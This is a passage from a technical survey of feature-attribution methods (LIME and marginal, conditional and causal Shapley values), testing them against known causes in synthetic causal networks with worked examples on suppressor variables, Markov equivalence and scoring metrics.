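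$$\mathrm{CATE}_i(z) = E[Y \mid do(X_i{=}1), Z{=}z] - E[Y \mid do(X_i{=}0), Z{=}z]$$

The CATE of A is 0.30 when B = 0 and 0.24 when B = 1. In the row being explained, where both roots equal 1, the CATEs are 0.24 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.6 for M and 0 for C.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the CATE as ground truth on a synthetic network. It conditions on the root variables, compares the feature's actual value with a baseline value, and measures the effect on the trained model's output instead of on the target. Measuring the output instead of the target does not change the values for A, B or M in the example if the classifier outputs the exact probability of Y = 1. But the value for C goes from 0 to 0.41, because the classifier's output rises with C even when an intervention sets C to 1.

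CATEs do not divide a prediction among the features either. The four values above add up to 1.02, more than any probability can be, because A and B act through M and the sum counts their effects again in M's value. Michiels and colleagues therefore compare only the rankings of the features.

### The Shapley values of a perfect classifier

Shapley values do divide up a prediction. Suppose a classifier has learned the probability of Y = 1 exactly. Its output then depends only on the Markov boundary, M and C:

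| M | C | P(Y=1 \| M, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.571 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.636 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.077 |

The average output is 0.461 and the output for the row to explain is 0.966, so there is a difference of 0.505 to divide among the features. Three definitions of v(S), the value function in the Shapley formula, are in common use:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

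$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Here x_S are the known values and S̄ is the set of unknown features. The marginal version fills in the unknown features from random rows of the data, regardless of the known values. The conditional version uses only rows that match the known values. The causal version sets the known features by intervention and samples the rest from the network.

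The names often cause confusion because many authors call the marginal version "interventional". According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default.

With the marginal version, the calculation for the example is short. Across the whole population, the probability of M = 1 is 0.435 and that of C = 1 is 0.377, so

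$$v(\{M\}) = 0.377(0.966) + 0.623(0.571) = 0.720$$

$$v(\{C\}) = 0.435(0.966) + 0.565(0.636) = 0.780$$

Averaging over the two possible orders of M and C gives

$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.720 - 0.461) + (0.966 - 0.780)\right] = 0.222$$

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.780 - 0.461) + (0.966 - 0.720)\right] = 0.282$$

A and B get zero because the output never depends on them. C, an effect of the target, ranks above M, the target's only direct cause. The classifier is as good as any classifier can be, and these are its exact marginal Shapley values, but a test that used total effects as the ground truth would still give this explanation a lower score.

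The other value functions take more steps because A and B can now receive credit. Since the classifier is exact, the conditional value of a set is the probability of Y = 1 given the known features. If only A is known, this is 0.65. The causal value of A alone is also 0.65, because A is a root and setting it has the same consequences as observing it. The two values differ for C alone, because observing C = 1 is evidence that M is 1, while forcing C to 1 doesn't change how often M is 1. The conditional value is therefore 0.857, and the causal value is 0.780, the same as the marginal value.

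| Value function | A | B | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.282 |
| Conditional | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.142 | 0.250 |
| Causal | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.162 | 0.220 |

Each row adds up to 0.505, apart from rounding. C ranks first in all three, even in the causal row, because the intervention in that row acts on the model's inputs and the model's output responds to C.

### A smaller network that separates the three

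Conditional and causal values are fairly close in this example, but in other cases one can be zero when the other is not. Take the network X → M, where X has mean 0 and variance 1 and M equals X plus independent noise of variance 1. Suppose the model's output is X. M has no influence on the output, so its causal value is 0. But knowing M = m helps to predict X, whose expected value is then m/2. Learning M before X therefore shifts the expected output by m/2, while learning it after X does not change it. M's conditional Shapley value is the average of these two shifts, m/4.

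Forcing M to the value m, however, gives no information about X, because effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. M's causal value is therefore zero, and so is its marginal value.

Causal and marginal values differ for a second model, whose output is M. Setting X to x shifts M by x on average, so X's causal value includes its effect through M. X's marginal value is zero because the model does not use X directly.

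| Model | Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = X | X | x | x − m/4 | x |
| f = X | M | 0 | m/4 | 0 |
| f = M | X | 0 | x/2 | x/2 |
| f = M | M | m | m − x/2 | m − x/2 |

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) makes this kind of comparison for four causal structures that produce the same data: X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₁, a hidden variable causes both, or each affects the other. Marginal values stay the same across all four structures, as do conditional values, but causal values depend on the structure. The paper also splits each causal value into two parts. The direct part is the change in output from plugging in the feature's value while the unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change in output when setting the feature's value shifts that distribution. For the model f = M, the causal credit of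 X is entirely indirect. Marginal values include only direct effects.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have argued for years about which value function is right. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an ongoing debate about when to use each one.

**The case for marginal values.** SHAP's inventors defined the method with conditional expectations and approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal expectations are the right definition and that attempts to "improve" the approximation are a mistake. Their example is a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ for two binary features that always have the same value. For an input of (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 1/2. Conditional Shapley values attribute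 half of this difference to x₂, although the model ignores x₂.

Their general argument distinguishes the features of a real person from the numbers someone feeds into an algorithm. The algorithm's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relations in the world. One can change a single input and leave the others alone, like editing one field of a loan application form. Because this intervention does not affect the other inputs, the causal value function reduces to the marginal one.

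**The case for conditional values.** Marginal values depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that cannot occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where filling in unknown features at random can produce a person who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband". The model has no training data for such combinations, so its output may be arbitrary. Conditional values avoid them, but are hard to compute on real data because the user must estimate a distribution for every possible set of known features. This is much less of a problem with a generated network, which determines all of these distributions.

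Conditional values can also reveal indirect use of a feature. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received conditional credit although the model had no access to it. The credit is misleading if the goal is to describe the model's formula, but it could alert an auditor that a model relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature its developers left out.

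Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and they tested one application of each kind. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then replaced each applicant's features with their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when marginal Shapley values set the order than when conditional ones did.

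This outcome is almost mathematically guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the change in output from replacing that feature with its average. The experiment also edits only one feature at a time. A real applicant who raised their income might also reduce their debts, and marginal Shapley values do not include such indirect effects.

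In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and computed an artificial drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped.

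However, an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, achieved a similar improvement with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. The advantage of conditional values therefore depended on the choice of model. The drug response was also a function of the genes, so no gene could be an effect of it. "True to the data" means true to the correlations in the data, and when the features include effects of the target, a feature correlated with the target may not be a cause of it. In the five-node network, conditional values give C almost twice as much credit as M.

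Heskes and colleagues argue for causal values over both versions when the goal is to explain a prediction in terms of how the world works. They trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for one in December, both with a temperature of about 13 degrees Celsius. The marginal values for temperature and season are nearly the same on the two days, with most of the credit going to temperature. But 13 degrees is mild for December and cool for October. Because season affects temperature, season gets part of the credit under causal values, and the explanations for the two days differ.

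The argument rests partly on psychological theories of how people explain events, and Heskes and colleagues leave it to later user studies to check whether people prefer these explanations. Causal values also require a causal order of the features, which is rarely available for a real dataset but always available for a generated network.

**The case for changing the order.** Frye and colleagues keep the conditional value function but give up the equal treatment of all orders:

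$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Using only the orders in which causes come before their effects favours root causes, while using only those in which effects come first favours immediate causes. Frye and colleagues motivate unequal weights with the example of a feature that completely determines another. Ordinary Shapley values split the credit equally between the two if they are equally informative, although a user might want all of it to go to the cause.

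In a test of root-cause weights on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and these features receive the credit when they can come before it in the order. In the five-node example, the only allowed orders start with A and B, followed by M and then C. The values become 0.179 for A, 0.101 for B, 0.060 for M and 0.166 for C, so M, the direct cause, drops to last place.

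Heskes and colleagues object that this remedy is unstable. In a model of the XOR function with two independent fair coins as inputs, ordinary Shapley values give each coin 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second doesn't change the data, but the asymmetric values jump to 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second. Asymmetric conditional values also credit a feature that shares a hidden cause with a feature the model uses, even if the first feature has no effect on the second.

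The XOR case is also an exception to the claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) that asymmetric and ordinary Shapley values are identical under the marginal value function. The claim holds for models that add up separate contributions, but when features interact, the order in which they are added matters even if they are independent.

Much of this dispute is about which question to ask. A bank can use marginal values to find out which fields of the form its model uses. An applicant needs causal values to find out how a change in their life would affect the model's output. A scientist cannot use either to find out what would change the target itself.

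### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

To answer the scientist's question, one can replace the model's output with the target in the causal value function, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. Jung and colleagues introduced this version as do-Shapley in 2022. In the five-node example, it gives 0.091 to A, 0.052 to B, 0.196 to M and 0 to C. The values add up to 0.339, which is how much the probability of Y = 1 rises, from 0.461 to 0.8, when someone sets all four features to 1.

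Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, define a similar game in which each feature is an action with a baseline level and a target level. If the effects add up, each action's share equals its conditional treatment effect; otherwise the two differ. Suppose the two actions are raising A from 0 to 1 and raising B from 0 to 1. Raising A alone adds 0.30 to the probability of Y = 1, and raising B alone adds 0.24, but raising both adds only 0.48. The Shapley formula divides the 0.48 into 0.27 for A and 0.21 for B.

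If the ground truth is each feature's effect on the target, every feature gets zero when the target is a disease and all the features are symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026) criticise do-Shapley for this in *cc-Shapley*. They want an explanation to credit features that are informative about the target, including the target's effects, but not features that only help to interpret other features.

In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, so the reading depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast. In their simulation, a large breakfast has a negative conditional Shapley value for the diabetes prediction, because it could also explain a high reading. A careless reader might conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Breakfast plays the same role as the sprinkler in the earlier rain example.

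Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the feature under study and intervene on the others:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

They average these differences with the usual Shapley weights. Forcing glucose to a value breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. In a faithful network, any feature that is independent of the target also gets zero. In the five-node example, A, B and M get the same values as under do-Shapley, while C gets 0.250, the same as its conditional value. C again ranks first, this time because it is a good indicator of Y. The four values add up to 0.589, more than the 0.505 difference between the prediction and the average, so they no longer divide up the prediction.

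### What actually happened in one case

All these definitions compare averages over many possible cases, which can hide the reason for a particular outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. Most people would say that her gender was the reason, since the bank never checked her credit score.

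The measures above miss this. The bank would still have rejected Alice for bad credit if she were a man, and for being a woman if she had good credit, so changing either feature alone has no effect. Shapley values do attribute the rejection to both features, but they don't distinguish between them. If half of the applicants are men and half have good credit, independently of each other, the average approval rate is 0.25 and each feature gets a Shapley value of −0.125.

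Theories of actual causation handle the case by holding some facts fixed. Alice did not fail a credit check, because there was none. If that fact stays fixed and her gender changes, she gets the loan, which identifies gender as the cause. The usual definition requires searching every set of facts that could be held fixed, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with a weighted average over these sets, estimated by sampling. A random network provides the complete causal model that their score requires, but the analyst still has to choose the weights.

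## What can an explanation method recover in principle?

Given a trained model and its data, an explanation method can in principle identify which features have a direct link to the target, but often not which of those features are causes. This can be shown mathematically, without running experiments.

### What Shapley values reveal about the graph

*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) studies Shapley values for a whole model instead of a single prediction. Its value function m(S) is the predictive performance a model can reach with only the features in S. The Shapley value of a feature X is a weighted average of the increments m(S ∪ {X}) − m(S) over all sets S of the other features.

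They assume a faithful network and a performance measure that reaches its maximum only when the model has the right conditional distribution P(T | S), where T is the target. An increment is then positive if X adds information about T to what S already provides, and zero otherwise. Three results follow:

- All increments of X are positive if and only if X is a parent or a child of the target.
- If no path connects X to the target, all its increments are zero, and so is its Shapley value.
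- If one feature screens off another from the target, it has the larger Shapley value. Screening off means that the second feature adds nothing once the model has the first, but not the other way round.

Some of a feature's increments can be zero even if the feature belongs to the Markov boundary. In the earlier example, knowing the state of the sprinkler doesn't change the probability of rain unless the state of the grass is also known.

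The five-node network (A → M ← B, M → Y → C, with Y as the target) is a numerical example of all this. Performance here is the reduction in the mean squared error of the predicted probability, a measure that satisfies the assumption.

| Feature | Relation to Y | Increments equal to zero, out of 8 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | indirect cause | 4 | 0.006 |
| B | indirect cause | 4 | 0.005 |
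| M | parent | 0 | 0.056 |
| C | child | 0 | 0.068 |

The increments of A and B are zero exactly when the model already has M, which screens them off from Y. A single zero increment proves that a feature is neither a parent nor a child of the target, but SHAP reports only the average, which is positive for A. Even the full set of increments cannot show that M is a cause of Y and C an effect, because both have eight positive increments.

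Plain accuracy does not satisfy the assumption as a performance measure, because a model can have the wrong probabilities and still make the best possible yes-or-no predictions. In the noisier version of the five-node network, the best prediction just copies C, so adding M to C does not improve accuracy at all, even though M is a parent.

### Two counterexamples

A larger Shapley value does not show that a feature is a cause, or that it is close to the target in the graph. In Ma and Tourani's first counterexample, A, B and C are independent normal variables with variance 4, and

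$$T = A + B + C + \varepsilon_T, \qquad S = A + B + C + \varepsilon_S$$

The two noise terms are independent and also have variance 4. S is neither a cause nor an effect of T, and it is useless to a model that has A, B and C. Performance is R², the share of T's variance that a linear regression explains:

| Features in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| One cause | 1/4 |
| Two causes | 1/2 |
| S alone | 9/16 |
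| One cause and S | 7/12 |
| Two causes and S | 5/8 |
| All three causes, with or without S | 3/4 |

Each cause gets a Shapley value of 95/576, about 0.165, while S gets 49/192, about 0.255. S ranks first because it summarises all three causes, which makes it the best single predictor. Selecting the top three features would therefore keep S and two of the causes, with an R² of 5/8, compared with 3/4 for the three causes.

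This failure depends on the kind of Shapley value. Ma and Tourani's m(S) treats missing features as the conditional value function does, by letting the remaining features act as proxies for them. But the best model of T gives S a coefficient of zero, so the marginal Shapley value and LIME coefficient of S are also zero.

The second counterexample is a discrete network with the arrows C → A, C → B, A → T and B → T. C takes four values with equal probability, one for each combination of A and B, and each of the two matches its intended value 95% of the time. T is usually 1 when A and B are equal (probability 0.9) and usually 0 when they differ (the probability of 1 is then 0.05 or 0.15). A alone therefore says almost nothing about T, and neither does B, but C gives away both at once. With accuracy as the performance measure, the probabilities give:

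| Features in the model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| A or B | 0.525 |
| C | 0.824 |
| C and one of A and B | 0.86 |
| A and B, with or without C | 0.9 |

(Ma and Tourani print 0.0525 for A or B alone, a misprint for 0.525.) They report Shapley values of 0.0903 for each parent and about 0.219 for C. So C, an indirect cause that a good model does not need, gets more credit than the two direct causes combined.

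But accuracy violates their own assumption, and this example depends on using accuracy. If performance is instead the reduction in mean squared error, the two parents together get 0.083, slightly more than C's 0.079. The conclusion does hold with squared error after a small change to the network. If A and B match their intended values 99% of the time instead of 95%, C gets 0.101 and the parents together get 0.060.

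Ma and Tourani prove that such cases exist but leave open how common they are. They also remark that a model trained by supervised learning is not guaranteed to reflect causal relations, so there is no reason to expect explanations of the model to reflect them.

### Same data, different causes

Could a better formula than the Shapley value tell causes from effects? Not always, because two networks with different causes can produce exactly the same data. Take two binary variables. In one network, X is a fair coin and Y copies it with probability 0.8. In the other, Y is the fair coin and X copies it with probability 0.8. Both networks give the same joint distribution:

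| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For both networks, a classifier that predicts Y from X learns a probability of 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0. SHAP then gives X = 1 a value of 0.3 in both. But the total causal effect of X on Y is 0.6 in the first network and 0 in the second. Any method that uses only the model and the data must give the same answer for both networks, so its estimate of the causal effect is wrong for at least one of them.

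The argument does not depend on how the method works or how many rows of data it has. If the two networks are equally common in a test, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is an effect of 0.3, which is off by 0.3 every time. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for estimators that learn from simulated causal models. With unlimited data, the best such estimator converges to the average effect across all models that fit the data, weighted by how common each model was in the simulations. Its error cannot fall below the variation in the effect among those models.

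Networks that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a graphical test for whether two causal models are equivalent. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) states that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same "vee structures", which are colliders whose two parents have no link between them.

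By this criterion, three networks on M, Y and C are equivalent:

| Network | Causes of Y |
|---|---|
| M → Y → C | M |
| M ← Y ← C | C |
| M ← Y → C | none |

Some ground truths are the same throughout an equivalence class. In all three networks, M and C are the neighbours of Y and also its Markov boundary. The data can therefore determine the correct answer when a test scores explainers against the Markov boundary, but may not when it scores them against parents, ancestors or total effects.

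*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the same distinction between fitting and intervening. All graphs in the class fit the observed distribution equally well, but they give different predictions for interventions. A modeller can remove the ambiguity by also specifying how the variables behave under intervention, but this is an assumption that the observed data cannot supply.

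Of the 25 DAGs on three variables, 21 have at least one equivalent. The exceptions are the empty graph and the three colliders. Larger graphs can contain more colliders, and these fix the direction of other arrows too. Adding A and B back to M → Y → C gives the five-node network, which has no equivalent. Reversing M → Y would create a new collider at M, with A and Y as unlinked parents, and reversing Y → C would create one at Y.

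With enough data, independence tests could therefore recover the whole five-node graph, assuming the network is faithful and has no hidden variables. LIME and SHAP do not perform such tests, so their failure to separate M from C is a limit of the methods, whereas the limit in the two-variable example comes from the data.

Assumptions about the form of the equations can also help identify causal direction. Flaxman and colleagues note that data from a linear network generally don't determine direction if the noise is Gaussian, but determine the entire graph if the noise is independent and non-Gaussian. Martin and Haufe relied on this when they generated 3,000 random linear SCMs with Laplace noise, which is non-Gaussian, and used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to infer each graph from the data without prior causal knowledge. A method may therefore pass a test on random networks because of the noise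 distribution the tester chose.

### Suppressor variables

Even without the question of direction, "important to the model" and "related to the target" can come apart. Suppose y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an instrument measures it with some interference d. A second instrument picks up only the interference:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The interference is unrelated to y, so x₂ is independent of y, and a model that uses only x₂ performs at chance. A model that uses only x₁ makes mistakes whenever the interference is strong. But because x₁ − x₂ = y, a linear model with weights 1 and −1 is always correct. Features like x₂, which improve a prediction but are not predictive on their own, are called suppressor variables. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example to show that the weights make both features look equally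 important.

Explanations of single predictions can look even stranger. In a row with y = 1 and d = −2, x₁ is −1 and x₂ is −2. The marginal Shapley values are −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂, so the only informative feature counts against the correct prediction and the uninformative one counts for it. If the interference has a standard normal distribution, the conditional Shapley values are 0.12 for x₁ and 0.88 for x₂. Here x₂ gets most of the credit because it corrects the guess of y = −1 that an observer would make from x₁ alone.

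*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical example of a disease that may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model subtracts an age-dependent baseline, which makes age a suppressor. A doctor who sees that age is "important" might conclude that it is a risk factor, or might distrust a sound model because they know age doesn't affect the disease.

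In the graph, y and x₂ are both parents of x₁, so a suppressor belongs to the target's Markov boundary because it shares a child with the target. The sprinkler and the carbohydrates in the breakfast example have the same position. Such features are common in random networks. In the ten-variable graphs with two neighbours per variable, the Markov boundary has 2.8 features on average, so an average of 0.8 are there only because they share a child with the target. Some of these features may still depend on the target, because another path may connect them to it.

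Ma and Tourani's result on screening off, at least as they state it, also fails when there are suppressors. Let y and d now be standard normal, and add a third feature x₃, which is y plus independent noise of variance 9. Since x₂ is independent of y whether or not we condition on x₃, the theorem implies that x₃ has the larger Shapley value. But with R² as the performance measure, the Shapley value is 0.24 for x₂ and only 0.05 for x₃. (Strictly, x₁ needs a little noise to keep the network faithful, but this barely changes the numbers.) The proof assumes that x₃ screens off x₂ whatever other features the model has, which is false once the model includes x₁. In the five-node network, this stronger condition holds for M.

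### Which explainers credit a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what a range of explainers do in a more general version of the example. Both features contain normal noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only x₁ also contains y. The best classifier is linear, and the ratio of its weights is

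$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -k, \qquad k = c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight can be the larger of the two. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, k is 1.01. If w₁ = 1, x₂ gets the following:

| Explainer | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|
| LIME | approximately proportional to −k |
| SHAP, marginal | −k x₂ |
| SHAP, conditional | ½c² h(x₁) − ½k x₂ |
| Permutation importance | 2c²s₁² |
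| Covariance with the model's output ("pattern") | 0 |

Here h(x₁) is the expected noise in x₁ given its value, so the conditional Shapley value of x₂ also depends on x₁. Permutation importance is the increase in the model's squared error after shuffling a feature's column. Integrated gradients add up the model's slope between a reference input and the actual one. They also assign importance to the suppressor, and counterfactual explanations include changes to it.

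The pattern method gives x₂ zero importance because the best classifier's output is uncorrelated with x₂. Two other methods, both based on the average output for each value of a feature, also give it zero. Wilming and colleagues attribute this success to the use of correlations in the training data, which most explainers ignore. That cannot be the whole reason, since conditional SHAP also uses the correlations but gives x₂ nonzero importance. The successful methods evaluate each feature on its own, whereas conditional SHAP also measures what x₂ adds once x₁ is known.

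These formulas followed a benchmark with linear data that the group published in 2022. It had 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, and each dataset contained 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class determined a signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contained only suppressors and noise. The researchers trained linear classifiers and scored how well explainers ranked the signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

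At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were nearly perfect, but LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well, and the pattern method came close to 1. But the pattern method had an advantage, because in linear data like these, covariance with a good model's output is almost the same as the association with the class that the benchmark defines as the truth.

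Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped Tetris blocks. One problem is linear and three are non-linear. In the first non-linear problem, the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it. In the second, the shapes appear at random positions and angles. In the third, an XOR problem, every image contains both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match. The backgrounds are white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlate, which turns background pixels near a shape into suppressors.

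Clark and colleagues ran 16 explainers on up to three kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a convolutional neural network, and required each classifier to reach at least 80% test accuracy. Their baselines were methods that ignore the classifier, including simple edge detectors. In most cases the explainers did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. An edge detector beat nearly all of them on the XOR problem and the random-position problem when the background was smooth. Explanations also differed between classifiers that solved the same problem, including in which parts of the background they falsely marked as important.

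Clark and colleagues blame suppressors for the lower scores with smoothed noise, but they also adjusted the signal strength to make each problem solvable. In the multiplicative problem, it was 0.64 with white noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. A simpler explanation for the edge detector's success is that a shape's outline stands out against a smooth background. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier may use only some of the pixels in a shape, and that an explanation highlighting just those is equally correct. Their scores still penalise such omissions, though less than false positives.

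### Is it a mistake to credit x₂?

An explainer of the model should arguably still credit x₂, because the model uses it. Chen and colleagues hold that most applications of explainers are meant to explain the model itself, and that credit should then go to the features it uses. An engineer who wants to predict what happens if the second instrument fails needs to know that the model relies on x₂. If x₂ gets stuck at zero and the interference is standard normal, the accuracy of the model x₁ − x₂ drops from 100% to 84%.

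Haufe and colleagues respond that people also use explanations for other purposes, such as finding new risk factors or deciding what to change in the world. For these purposes, they propose that, at minimum, a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the interference grows stronger, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same. Similarly, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may be removing the influence of sex from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) applies this argument to images, where a model may subtract a watermark from the pixels beneath it. In that case, high importance for the watermark does not mean that the model uses it as a shortcut to the class.

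Many researchers also check explanations by deleting or scrambling the features that an explainer ranks highest and seeing whether the model gets worse. This test cannot rule out explainers that credit suppressors, because scrambling a suppressor such as x₂ makes the model worse, as Haufe and colleagues point out.

Requiring an association would also reject both coins in the earlier XOR example, although together they determine the target. *XAI-TRIS* counts the pixels of both shapes as important in its XOR problem, although each pixel on its own carries no information about the class. For this reason, Martin and Haufe accept that measures of one feature at a time are insufficient. The causal graph distinguishes the coins from x₂, because the coins are parents of the target, while x₂ is only a parent of the target's child.

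In a test on a random network, whether crediting x₂ counts as correct therefore depends on the choice of ground truth. Crediting x₂ is accurate for the model and consistent with the Markov boundary, but it is scored as a false positive if the ground truth is the target's causes or the features associated with the target.

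## How do LIME and SHAP score against known causes?

LIME and SHAP match the causes in a generated network fairly well when every feature affects the target directly and independently of the others, but poorly in most other networks. The size of the mismatch depends on the score used and on easily overlooked choices, such as the units of the features.

### Scoring an explanation

Explanations and causal effects come on different scales, so testers usually turn both into shares. Take the five-node network (A → M ← B, M → Y → C, with Y as the target), with total causal effects as the ground truth, and let SHAP explain a classifier that has learned the exact probability of Y = 1. SHAP produces one value per feature and row. To get a single number per feature, testers average the absolute values over all rows. Dividing each list by its sum gives the shares:

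| Feature | Total effect | Share | Mean absolute Shapley value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.247 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.549 | 0.211 | 0.483 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.517 |

The total absolute error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns of shares. Here it is 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means all the credit went to features with no effect.

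Kendall's tau looks only at the order of the features, pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{n_{\text{same}} + n_{\text{opposite}}}$$

SHAP correctly puts M above A and B, but wrongly puts C above M, A and B. It ties A with B, so that pair doesn't count, and tau is (2 − 3)/(2 + 3) = −0.2. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, and here it is −0.32. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the strongest cause in the explanation. M comes second, so the reciprocal rank is 1/2.

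To interpret such scores, a tester needs to know what an uninformative explanation would get. One way to find out is to shuffle the explainer's numbers among the features:

| Score | Best possible | SHAP | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total absolute error | 0 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

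On this network, the exact Shapley values of a perfect classifier do no better than chance at identifying causes. The chance level of the reciprocal rank also depends on the number of features n:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Ranking features at random gives a single true cause an expected reciprocal rank of 0.52 with four features, 0.31 with nine and 0.13 with thirty, so an average over datasets of different sizes is hard to interpret.

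Ties in the true ranking can distort tau when many features are irrelevant. These features all have a true contribution of zero, but an explainer usually gives each a slightly different score, so their order is noise. With two causes and eight irrelevant features, 28 of the 45 pairs contain only irrelevant features. If the tester put these eight in an arbitrary "true" order instead of dropping those 28 pairs, an explainer that ranked both causes correctly would get an average tau of only 0.38.

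LIME's attributions vary between runs on the same input because it draws new altered copies of that input each time. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bins and compared the resulting change in age's attribution with the change between two runs on identical input. The change from binning was larger in only two of six conditions for LIME, both with the coarsest bins, and in all six for SHAP.

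Finally, the tester has to count networks, not rows. All rows from one network share a graph and parameters, so more rows cannot show how an explainer does on other networks. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 between networks and 0.3 between rows of the same network. With K networks and n rows from each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{K} + \frac{0.3^2}{Kn}}$$

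For five networks with 100 rows each, that is 0.13. Treating the 500 rows as independent would give 0.02. Published tests vary widely in how many networks or datasets they use. Michiels and colleagues drew five random graphs for each number of features, and *Causal SHAP* (2025), which proposes a graph-aware version of SHAP, uses two synthetic datasets. Flaxman and colleagues used 500 networks of each kind.

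### Five hundred linear datasets

In his master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *Looking at Explainable AI Methods Through The Lens of Causality*, Ashrafi Asli (2023) compared LIME and SHAP with known causes. He used DoWhy to generate more than 500 datasets of 10,000 points each. The relationships were linear, which should favour LIME and SHAP, since both approximate the model with a linear function. He chose the coefficients at random within a range, except in a few cases where he set them by hand. He split the numerical outcome at zero to get two classes.

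One feature in each dataset is called the treatment, T. The graphs belong to four families:

- Direct causes: T and the other relevant features each have one arrow, to the target.
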